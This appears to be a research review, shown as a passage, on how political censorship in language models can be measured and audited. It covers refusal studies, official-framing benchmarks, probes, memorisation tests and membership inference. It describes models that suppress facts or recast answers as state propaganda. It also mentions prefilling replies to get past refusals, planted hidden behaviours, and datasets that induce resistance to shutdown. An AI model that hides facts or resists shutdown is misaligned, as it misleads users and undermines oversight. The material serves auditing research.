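The models behind these averages differed widely. A *Fortune* article by Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, but wrote all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick didn't treat all the restrictive countries alike, refusing all five requests about Xi but none about Turkey's president.

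These refusals are weak evidence about censored training data. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. A model can learn about such laws from accurate, uncensored text, and post-training that encourages caution about illegal activity could then lead it to refuse. Two models refused nothing, which also suggests that the developers' choices matter a lot. A refusal to write a flyer doesn't show what a model believes about the government. Osmonbekov also notes that neither this study nor the one by Waight and colleagues shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

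### Learned text and live search

A web search can bring state media into an answer without changing the model, so an audit of what a model learned in training has to turn search off or use a version without a search tool. The difference between what a model learned and what it found by searching is central to a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that it exists to get its material into AI systems.

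NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some cited the network's articles as sources. Because NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its questions were leading or written as if by a propagandist, the test doesn't measure how often chatbots would repeat these claims to ordinary users.

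Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often while warning that the claims were disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered, so they blamed a lack of better sources, known as a data void, more than successful manipulation of the models.

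The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because NewsGuard asked about claims that the network had pushed, while the later study found that the network's sites appear mostly where few others have written on the subject. Neither shows that the network's text changed any model's weights, since a chatbot that cites a page has usually retrieved it. Retrieval is also easier to fix than training, because a search provider can exclude a website within hours, while a developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

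Censorship can also create a data void. A government that prevents independent reporting on an event and then publishes its own account leaves a chatbot's search tool with little else to find. Excluding the government's websites would stop the chatbot from repeating that account, but it might then have no sources on the event.

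## Models built under Chinese censorship rules: effects of data and of later training

American and Chinese developers both train their models partly on censored Chinese text. Chinese regulators do not approve the American models' answers, but they require Chinese developers to filter their training data and train their models to answer acceptably. A censored answer from a Chinese model could therefore result from the state's censorship of the text, the developer's own filtering, or post-training.

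### Refusals and wrong answers on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models about 145 people, events, laws and organisations connected with Chinese politics. The topics included protests censored on social media and subjects whose Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. The researchers asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

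| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% |

The gap in refusals is much clearer than the gap in accuracy. A response counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer, such as the facts that Gao Yu was a journalist and that she was arrested. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were not reliably worse than GPT-3.5 on this measure, but a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to get one wrong. If the rates are shares of all responses, BaiChuan's 8 percent rate of completely inaccurate responses amounts to about 21 percent of the questions it answered.

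Pan and Xu describe three patterns among the inaccurate answers, which they call refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about "democracy activist" Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In avoidance, the answer leaves out the main facts. One answer about internet censorship said the government manages the internet according to law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. In fabrication, the model invents something, as in the reply that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

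The reply about Wei seems to come from post-training, because it appeals to official sources instead of giving a different account of his life. The reply about internet censorship is harder to trace because it resembles the government's description, which a model could learn either from a corpus full of official statements or from post-training that rewards such answers.

Refusals also clustered around certain subjects. According to Pan and Xu's supplement, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely refused questions about China's leaders, policies or historical events. The other Chinese models followed a similar order. The state publishes plenty of acceptable text about its leaders, so a model can answer questions about them without breaking the rules.

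### Whether censored text alone could explain the gap

Pan and Xu argue that differences in training data cannot fully explain why Chinese models refuse more. They make three comparisons, and each has a weakness.

The models refused more in Chinese than in English, as expected if Chinese text were part of the cause. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence against censored Chinese text as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out the developer's filtering of training data. If a developer excludes a foreign news site to meet the Chinese standard, the model will have gaps in its knowledge whichever language the user writes in.

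Measuring refusals is also more likely to reveal effects of post-training than effects of censored data. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of AI assistants apologising for being unable to answer, so models learn to do this mainly in post-training. Censored text should have more effect on what a model says when it does answer. Ignorance could still add to the refusal count, because Pan and Xu included the phrase "I do not know".

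Their next comparison uses 30 less sensitive topics, among them Xi Jinping, China's Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics, so weaker technology or different customers can't easily explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. Censored training data could still explain it, because Chinese text covers the less sensitive topics more openly. The researchers had searched Baidu for all 30 to make sure that information on them was available there. A model with no political post-training might therefore do better on these topics because its training data contained more about them.

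The last comparison is between Chinese models released before and after China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules, and it refused far less often than the three later models. The state had already been censoring Chinese text for decades, so if that text were enough to cause refusals, ChatGLM should have refused about as often as the others. Of the three comparisons, this one best separates the effects of old censorship from those of the new rules, but it relies on a single earlier model. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate. The new rules also cover training data, so the later models may differ from ChatGLM in both their data and their post-training.

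Pan and Xu call their study observational and say it doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. They also kept the wording of each question fixed, but a model might respond differently if a question called Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a "pro-democracy activist".

### Probes for political sensitivity

Examining a model's internals might show whether it recognises a sensitive question before it refuses. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on nine openly available models, eight Chinese and one from Microsoft, to separate 24 politically sensitive questions from 24 matched questions on other subjects. The probes separated them perfectly in every model, at every layer Frank tested (a layer is one of the successive stages in which a model processes text).

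That result is worthless on its own. The probe multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. In Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the activations at each layer consist of 4,096 numbers. Training the probe amounts to solving

w · xᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 48,

where xᵢ holds the activations for question i, yᵢ is +1 for a sensitive question and −1 for a control, and w holds the probe's weights. With 48 equations and 4,096 unknowns, there is almost always a solution, whatever the labels are. Frank confirmed this by shuffling the labels at random, and the probes still reached 100 percent from an early layer onwards. Probes that separated questions about food from questions about technology did equally well.

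A better test is to try a probe on a topic that was not in its training set. Frank trained probes on five of six topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested them on the sixth. At each model's best layer, the probes classified 93.8 to 100 percent of the held-out questions correctly, averaged across topics. In a similar test with shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out questions fell to about 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as something these topics share.

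The exact percentages are less reliable because some topics had only two test questions and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the average across a range of layers fixed in advance was 78.8 percent, compared with 94.8 percent at the best layer.

Recognising a sensitive topic isn't a sign of censorship either. The probe for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99.0 percent, and that model could have learned from ordinary text that these subjects are contentious. Recognising a topic also doesn't show that the model has learned what happened. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text after most of the medical content was removed from their training data.

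Models that recognise the same topics can answer questions about them very differently. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and found propaganda in 94 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78 percent of those from a small DeepSeek model. GLM-4's answers contained no propaganda, and 88 percent were accurate. Phi-4-mini evaded 59 percent of the questions. The DeepSeek model was built on a Qwen model, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

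### Results of weakening the internal signal

Frank then weakened the internal direction associated with political sensitivity in four of the models and compared their answers before and after. Weakening a direction adds no information, so if a model answers correctly afterward, its weights must already have contained the facts. Weakening unrelated directions, such as one for formality, had little effect on refusals.

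Frank reports that three of the four models then gave accurate answers, but the sample is small and the improvement was smaller than this suggests. Human coders judged 32 responses before the change and 32 after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, and partly factual ones from five to seven. These models had refused only 4 to 10 percent of questions before the change, and one of them was Microsoft's. The test confirms that the models knew many of the facts, but most of that was already clear from their ordinary answers.

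The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but invented events instead, such as describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Of 96 responses, 39 percent described the wrong event, 20 percent gave a wrong date and only 1 percent were accurate. (The paper's text puts wrong events and dates at 72 percent, which seems to include answers that were entirely off topic.) Frank attributes this to the model storing its recognition of a sensitive topic together with its facts about that topic, so that weakening one damages the other.

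These inventions don't establish that Qwen3-8B never learned the facts. The change had clearly harmed the model more generally, since 19 percent of the responses were incoherent, and elicitation tests on Qwen3 models point to suppressed knowledge. Failing to recover a fact by altering a model is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from its training data.

In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank put 120 questions from 15 political categories to Qwen3-8B. The model refused only nine, including all eight about Tiananmen. Post-training aimed at Tiananmen would produce this pattern, whereas deleting a subject from the corpus would not normally lead a model to refuse questions about one famous event and answer nearly all others.

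### From refusal to reframing

A model can also comply with censorship rules by answering every question in the government's terms. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 questions in Chinese. A language model then rated how closely the answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's account, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). Qwen2.5 refused one question, Qwen3 refused four, and two versions of Qwen3.5 refused none. Across these generations, the average rating of the answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00.

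The fall in refusals from 25 percent to zero is a change from four questions to none, and it followed a rise. The framing was also close to the maximum from the start. Frank found that language models overestimate this kind of bias. In another part of the study, one judge labelled 43 answers as evasive in the party's favour, and a human reader agreed on only 14.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in a much larger study of models that interpret images, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They collected 21,708 responses from seven Chinese models and two others. Most requests asked a model to describe a picture, such as a photograph of a protest, while others named a subject without a picture. The researchers counted a response as official framing if it advanced the government's narrative over the documented facts,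 such as one that described the tanks near Tiananmen in 1989 as a "military parade". The table shows four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 responses from each.

| Model | Refused | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Language models did the labelling here too, but three human experts checked a sample of 200 responses. The main judge model found fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts labelled as official framing, so the true rates of official framing are probably higher. Four generations are also too few to establish a statistical trend, and the models differ in size and design.

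Better image recognition may explain part of the rise. A model can't apply the official framing to a photograph's subject if it doesn't recognise that subject, and newer models probably recognise more. Across the study, official framing appeared in 36.5 percent of responses when the request named the subject without a picture, but in only 9.8 percent when the model was given a picture of the same subject. Newer Qwen models also wrote about four times as much per answer, which left more room for a political comment.

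Reframing is harder for users to notice than refusals, and harder for auditors to count. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals in this study but only 4.6 percent of the responses with official framing. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore have rated the newer Qwen models as less censored than Qwen2-VL.

Not every Chinese developer has moved in this direction. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 questions on subjects politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of them, according to *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on the Czech news site Jarvis AI. The DeepSeek model that Pan and Xu tested in 2025 refused about 36 percent, although the questions were different.

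### DeepSeek's reasoning compared with its answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also look for suppression by comparing the reasoning with the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. For 12 topics, the service returned an error or nothing. For all the others, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords, but for 72 topics (11.1 percent of the 646), the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

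An answer that omits every keyword is usually an evasion, so the 72 cases are good evidence of suppression. They are weaker evidence of latent knowledge, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, and a model can repeat the name of an incident without knowing anything about it.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for changes in the content of R1's answers. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. Compared with these replies, R1's own answers on specific events more often left out words such as "fact" and "transparency". Its answers on broader issues more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*. The comparison probably misses some censorship, because V3 comes from the same developer and may leave out the same things. It may also count some harmless differences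 in wording as censorship.

The model may not have caused the 12 missing answers. Four of the requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that a separate filter had blocked them.

### Official rhetoric about other countries

Censorship training can also affect answers to questions that aren't about China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cuisine to human rights. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then wrote mostly about China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party.

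Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country the question was about. The table lists the ten topics where material about China most often substantially displaced the subject, and gives the share of answers in which this happened. It leaves out questions about Taiwan itself.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
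| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

The answers depended more on the subject of the question than on the country. They treated friendly and hostile countries similarly. Questions about food or geography produced normal answers unless they were about Taiwan. About 68 percent of the 551 English answers with substantial displacement hardly addressed the country.

It is hard to explain by pretraining alone why a model would answer a question about human rights in Estonia with a standard statement about China. A model that relied on its corpus should mostly produce text about Estonia, even if that text were wrong or biased. The statement about China looks more like the effect of post-training that rewards official language whenever a topic seems sensitive. The model could still have learned phrases such as "community with a shared future for mankind" from state media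 in the corpus.

CEIAS asked each question only once per language. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosting companies. Some of those companies may add their own instructions, so the displaced answers might not come entirely from the models' weights.

Qwen's low rate here doesn't mean it is less censored on China itself. CEIAS describes a China Media Project investigation into the rules Qwen3 appeared to follow. For questions about China, the model produced rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive", while its rules for Kenya or Belgium called for neutrality. This difference matches CEIAS's results and Frank's, though a model's description of its own rules doesn't prove how its developer trained it.

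### Differences between Chinese developers

Chinese developers all work under the same rules and can collect the same censored web pages, but their models behave differently. In Aleph Alpha's benchmark, the share of balanced answers ranged from 17 to 41 percent among six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi). The share was 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for the French model Mistral Small. As Jarvis AI points out, Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in this comparison, since it sells AI systems to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign ones.

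Some Chinese models criticise the government openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash gave an answer that begins with "Yes" (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Zhipu's models also stood out in the other studies. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, GLM-4 gave mostly accurate answers in Frank's, and GLM-5 rarely changed the subject in CEIAS's English test. If all the developers train on censored web text, it can't explain these differences, although they may filter it differently.

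Comparing two Zhipu models comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training. GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 have the same design, and Frank describes them as differing in post-training. On the 16 questions in Chinese, GLM-4's answers averaged 1.08 on the scale of official framing and GLM-Z1's averaged 3.75. If the two models also learned from the same pretraining corpus, which Frank did not check, post-training would account for the whole difference. GLM-Z1 refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese, but it had clearly learned the facts, since it answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen.

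Censorship can also spread to developers outside China through post-training data. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to about 3,500 post-training examples that Chinese models had generated. Those are only 0.04 percent of the 9.3 million examples, and nobody has tested the explanation by retraining the model without them.

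### How much comes from data and how much from post-training

None of these studies directly measures how much of the censorship comes from training data and how much from later training, and the split probably depends on the kind of censorship. Refusals come mainly from post-training. They are closely tied to particular topics, they vary widely between Chinese developers, and some models that refuse to state a fact in one language can state it in another.

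For official framing, data probably matters more. Yang and colleagues found that all nine of their models used it more often in Chinese, including the two whose developers are not Chinese:

| Developers | Official framing in English | Official framing in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (seven models) | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Other (two models) | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Here language has about as large an effect as origin, whereas Pan and Xu found that origin mattered much more. The most likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, which also measured the content of answers rather than refusals, language mattered slightly more than origin. However, Yang and colleagues point out that a difference between languages doesn't prove that pretraining data is responsible. Doing most of a model's political post-training in Chinese would produce the same pattern.

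The developers of the two non-Chinese models had no duty to follow China's rules, so the official framing in those models presumably comes mostly from their training text. Across both languages, the Chinese models used official framing 3.2 times as often as the other two according to the main judge, or 1.6 times as often according to the second. On those figures, ordinary training data could account for roughly 30 to 60 percent of the official framing in the Chinese models. The rest would come from what Chinese developers do differently, including both filtering and post-training.

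That range could be too low, because Chinese developers probably train on a larger share of Chinese text, which would increase the contribution of data. It could also be too high, because the framing in the other two models might come partly from a general tendency to describe pictures in positive terms. Asking a Chinese developer's model the same questions before and after post-training would be a more direct test.

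These studies provide the least evidence about missing facts, because many of their questions are about famous events that English text covers at length. Pan and Xu's list includes some obscure events, such as a 2013 protest in a village in Xiamen, but they report accuracy only for the whole list.

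## Whether an auditor can infer the curation from the finished model

Suppose an auditor asks a finished model about a small local protest, and the model gets it wrong. Platforms may have deleted the posts about the protest before any developer collected them (deletion). The developer may have trained the model not to report what it learned (suppression). Or hardly anyone may have written about the protest (obscurity). All three would produce the same wrong answer, so the auditor can't identify the cause from that answer alone.

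### Working backwards from a failed answer

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H once the auditor has seen some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(E | H′) × P(H′),

where the sum covers every explanation under consideration. An explanation becomes more probable if it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did, on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor initially considers deletion, suppression and obscurity equally likely. The chance that the model fails to answer is 0.9 under deletion or suppression and 0.8 under obscurity. After the model fails, the auditor tries elicitation, which has a 0.8 chance of recovering the fact if the model is suppressing it and a 0.1 chance otherwise, since a few stray texts may have mentioned the protest.

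| Explanation | At the start | After the failed answer | If elicitation then succeeds | If elicitation then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Suppression | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Obscurity | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The auditor learns almost nothing from the failed answer. If elicitation succeeds, suppression becomes by far the best explanation. If it fails, suppression becomes unlikely, but the auditor still can't tell deletion from ordinary ignorance. The odds between deletion and obscurity stay at 9 to 8, however many rounds of elicitation the auditor tries, because elicitation is equally likely to fail under both.

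To separate deletion from obscurity, the auditor could ask the model about comparable events that no government had a reason to censor. Suppose the model answers most of those questions correctly, so the auditor lowers the probability of a failed answer under obscurity from 0.8 to 0.2. After the same two failures, the probability of deletion would then be 0.69, and that of the other two explanations 0.15 each. Comparable events are hard to choose because they should have attracted about as much writing as the protest would have without censorship, and nobody can observe that amount.

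Even strong evidence of deletion would not identify who was responsible. A platform might have removed the posts, the developer might have filtered them out, or the witnesses might have decided not to write. If each of these leaves the same corpus, and the developer trains on it in the same way, the resulting models will be identical, and an auditor cannot tell which explanation is right by testing the model, even with full access to the weights.

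Post-training has a similar problem, because very different data can produce the same behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, ran an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways their content doesn't suggest. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, an average of more than 800 per behaviour.

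Even predicting a model's behaviour from its training data, which is easier than inferring the data from the behaviour, was hard. In 63 percent of trials, machine learning researchers who read the data correctly identified a behaviour it would cause, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language model was right in 86 percent. The datasets came from a search that favoured unpredictable effects, so typical post-training data may be easier to interpret.

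### Completing phrases from state media

An auditor with only black-box access can look for traces of particular texts. Comparing answers in two languages may suggest that state text influenced a model, but it doesn't identify the text. Phrase completion can come closer to identifying it, because models memorise a small part of their training data and will continue a memorised passage almost word for word when given the beginning.

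Waight and colleagues used this method in their second study, in which five American models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of the twenty-word phrases from state media. They used a regression to find the phrases that best distinguish state media from other Chinese web pages. To score a continuation, they counted the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the real ending, and divided by the length of the longer text. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes when the longer text has 20 characters.

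A model might complete a slogan simply because the slogan is predictable, so the researchers also estimated how predictable the phrases were. The state phrases were less predictable than the common web phrases used for comparison, some of which were standard copyright notices. The models also completed some state phrases that were 30 words long, though at lower rates.

A stricter test used one three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Across the five models, 50 of about 32,500 attempts succeeded, or roughly 0.15 percent, and 26 of those were with Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues treat these successes as proof that the models had trained on some full articles, not as an estimate of how many.

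Some of the 50 passages are better evidence than others. One announces an interest rate cut in May 2015, and three models continued it with the correct new rates for loans and deposits. Others are messages of condolence from Xi Jinping, which follow a formula that a model could have learned from similar messages. A few prompts already contained most of the ending, because a photo caption had repeated the article's opening sentence. Claude Sonnet's only success was on one of these, so the evidence about that model depends on the shorter phrases.

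The team has since repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases, and that models still complete state phrases more often than general web text. The size of the increase is uncertain because the procedure changed. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed replies of up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 in the original study. They also searched the whole reply for the best match, rather than comparing only its beginning. They rescored the older models in the same way, but the newer models' longer replies have more places where a match could occur.

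A completed phrase is good evidence that the model trained on state text or on a copy of it, which could have come from almost any website. It doesn't show how much of that text the corpus contained, or whether the text changed the model's opinions. A failed completion shows very little, because the original five models missed more than 90 percent of the phrases even though the researchers had chosen those most likely to be memorised.

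The method is also poorly suited to finding deletions, because the auditor needs a copy of the text to use as a prompt. The auditor has nothing to test if a platform removed every copy of a post or if the author never wrote it.

### Membership inference

Auditors use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, even when the model can't recite it. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar unseen text. Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

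These methods have performed poorly on models trained on large corpora. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested them on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile, an open corpus. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues give two reasons. First, models make few passes over a very large corpus, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, seen and unseen text are hard to separate, because a new document often resembles or quotes documents in the corpus. State news would be an extreme case of the second problem, since many outlets print the same sentences.

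The methods might have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) tried one of the strongest, which compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. They used this attack on models with up to 1 billion weights and trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens from C4. The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outside auditor could hardly afford to train many reference models at the scale of a commercial model.

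In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods can succeed on language models, but only when the auditor combines evidence from multiple documents. They attribute most earlier successes to badly designed tests, in which the training texts and unseen texts differed in some other way that the methods could detect. For example, if all the unseen texts were newer, a method could do well just by recognising their age.

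### A statistical test for collections of documents

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents a method that combines evidence in this way while limiting false accusations. The method splits each document into chunks and measures in several ways how well the model predicts each one. It then combines the measurements into a score for the document, giving extra weight to chunks with strong evidence because a model may have memorised only a few passages.

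The auditor compares this score with the scores of n documents that are known to be absent from the training data:

p = (1 + the number of comparison documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A document that scores higher than all 99 comparison documents gets a p-value of 0.01. A document the model had never seen would score that high at most 1 percent of the time, as long as it came from the same kind of source as the comparison documents.

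| Documents | When the model saw them | AUC | Training documents detected at a 1 percent false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pretraining | 0.755 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% |

The AUC was higher for fine-tuning data. Niu and colleagues think this may be because the models saw that data repeatedly. An auditor may therefore be more likely to detect the texts a developer used to teach a model how to answer political questions than the texts from which it first learned about politics.

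For the scientific papers, the method was much better at detecting training data in a collection than at identifying which papers came from it. When half the papers in a collection came from the training data, a test of the whole collection detected this about 75 percent of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. But when the method listed individual training papers, with no more than 10 percent false accusations expected, it found fewer than 10 percent of them. Even when every paper in the collection came from the training data, it found only 11 to 13 percent.

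### Why a test for presence is not a test for absence

The results for scientific papers also show that an auditor learns little when such a test doesn't flag a paper. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a paper was in the corpus, and uses the threshold with a 1 percent false alarm rate. If the test flags the paper, the probability rises to 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.01), or 94 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.844 / (0.844 + 0.99), or 46 percent. The test flags a paper only when there is strong evidence that the model saw it, so it misses 84 percent of the papers that the model did see.

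In principle, if the test flagged none of several hundred articles about a banned event, but often flagged similar articles about other subjects, the auditor would have some evidence that a filter had removed articles about the event. But the two sets of articles would have to match closely. Niu and colleagues warn that differences in topic, date or source can change the scores whether or not the model trained on the documents. In one check on the medical data, they used more long answers as comparison documents, and the share of false accusations rose above the 10 percent limit when few of the tested records came from the training data. Exiles' accounts of a banned protest could differ from ordinary Chinese news in topic, date and source.

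The method also needs more access than most commercial chatbots give. The auditor needs the probability of each token in a text, and some measurements require the model's full list of probabilities for the next token. The auditor also needs some documents whose status is already known, which may require the developer's cooperation.

An auditor might also want to know which version of a text a model trained on, such as an article from Russian Wikipedia or the edited copy in Ruwiki. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem in fine-tuning, where the auditor tries to tell whether a developer trained a model on prompts that another model had rewritten. The rewriting changed the probabilities that the trained model gave to the answer's tokens, and the method could detect this change. However, the auditor has to know that the example was in the training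 data in one form or the other, and needs the model from before fine-tuning to train a practice version. Nobody has shown that this works for politically edited text in pretraining.

### Evidence from the tokenizer

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers commonly build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. Common Chinese character pairs merge early if the sample contains a lot of Chinese, and late or never if it contains little. Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers can use the order of the merges to estimate how much of the sample was in each language and how much was code.

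A tokenizer's merges reveal the broad make-up of the training text but not whether it covers a particular event. A sequence of characters needs to be very common to get its own token. A token for an entire party slogan might be a sign of flooding, but the lack of one for a dissident's name isn't evidence of censorship, since most names don't have one. Developers can also build a tokenizer from a small sample of their data or reuse one from an older model, so its merges may not match the corpus at all.

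Tokenizers are more useful for identifying which family a model belongs to. Services that charge by the token usually report how many tokens a request used. An auditor without access to the weights can send unusual strings and compare the reported counts with those of known tokenizers.

### Searching for refused topics

An auditor who doesn't know which subjects a developer has restricted can search for them automatically. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method by Rager and colleagues (2025) that crawls a model to list its forbidden topics. The method uses prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there, which can get past a refusal that would normally come at the start.

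Such a search can find restrictions that nobody thought to ask about, and the results are evidence about the developer's policy. It can easily miss a model that reframes instead of refusing, as the newer Qwen models do. It is also unlikely to find a deletion, because a model has no basis for listing an event that its corpus never mentioned.

### Comparing a model's activations with a reference

An auditor who has the weights can look for unusual behaviour without depending on the model's answers. Haselhorst and colleagues start with the model under test and a public reference model. They train the reference to reproduce the tested model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Afterwards, the two models should process ordinary prompts in nearly the same way. Few of those prompts touch on any hidden behaviour, so the reference doesn't learn to imitate it. The auditor then gives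 both models a new prompt x and computes the residual score

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(tested, x)‖,

where hₗ holds the activations at layer l for the last token of the prompt. A high score means that the tested model is processing the prompt in a way the reference did not learn. A second version of the score ignores the size of the activations and compares only their direction.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts covering a wide range of subjects. In models with a planted hidden behaviour, the prompts that triggered it had direction scores 7 to 205 standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts.

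They then tested the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, using the version before post-training as the starting point for the reference. Politically sensitive topics about China ranked first of the 518 groups, roughly four standard deviations above ordinary prompts. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the two corresponding versions of Llama 2, and the same group scored below average, so post-training does not produce the high score in every model. The signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model of similar size, where the sensitive topics did not reach the top ten.

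In one passage of the paper's appendix, Haselhorst and colleagues say they are highly confident that Qwen's developer deliberately trained this behaviour into the model. Elsewhere they explicitly avoid making that claim, and the experiment supports only the more cautious position. It shows that post-training changed how the model processes these topics, but not why. Alibaba may have trained the model to avoid them, or the post-training data may have contained many ordinary conversations about Chinese politics. Llama 2 is also an imperfect control because it was trained on so little Chinese text. A better control would be a model with extensive post-training in Chinese, but none aimed at politics.

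Comparing the two Qwen versions could not have detected deletion, because both learned from the same pretraining corpus and an event missing from it would cause no difference between them. A reference model from another developer might expose the gap, but two unrelated models also differ for many reasons other than deletion. Haselhorst and colleagues found that some difference on sensitive prompts is normal whenever two developers have trained their models to refuse in different ways.

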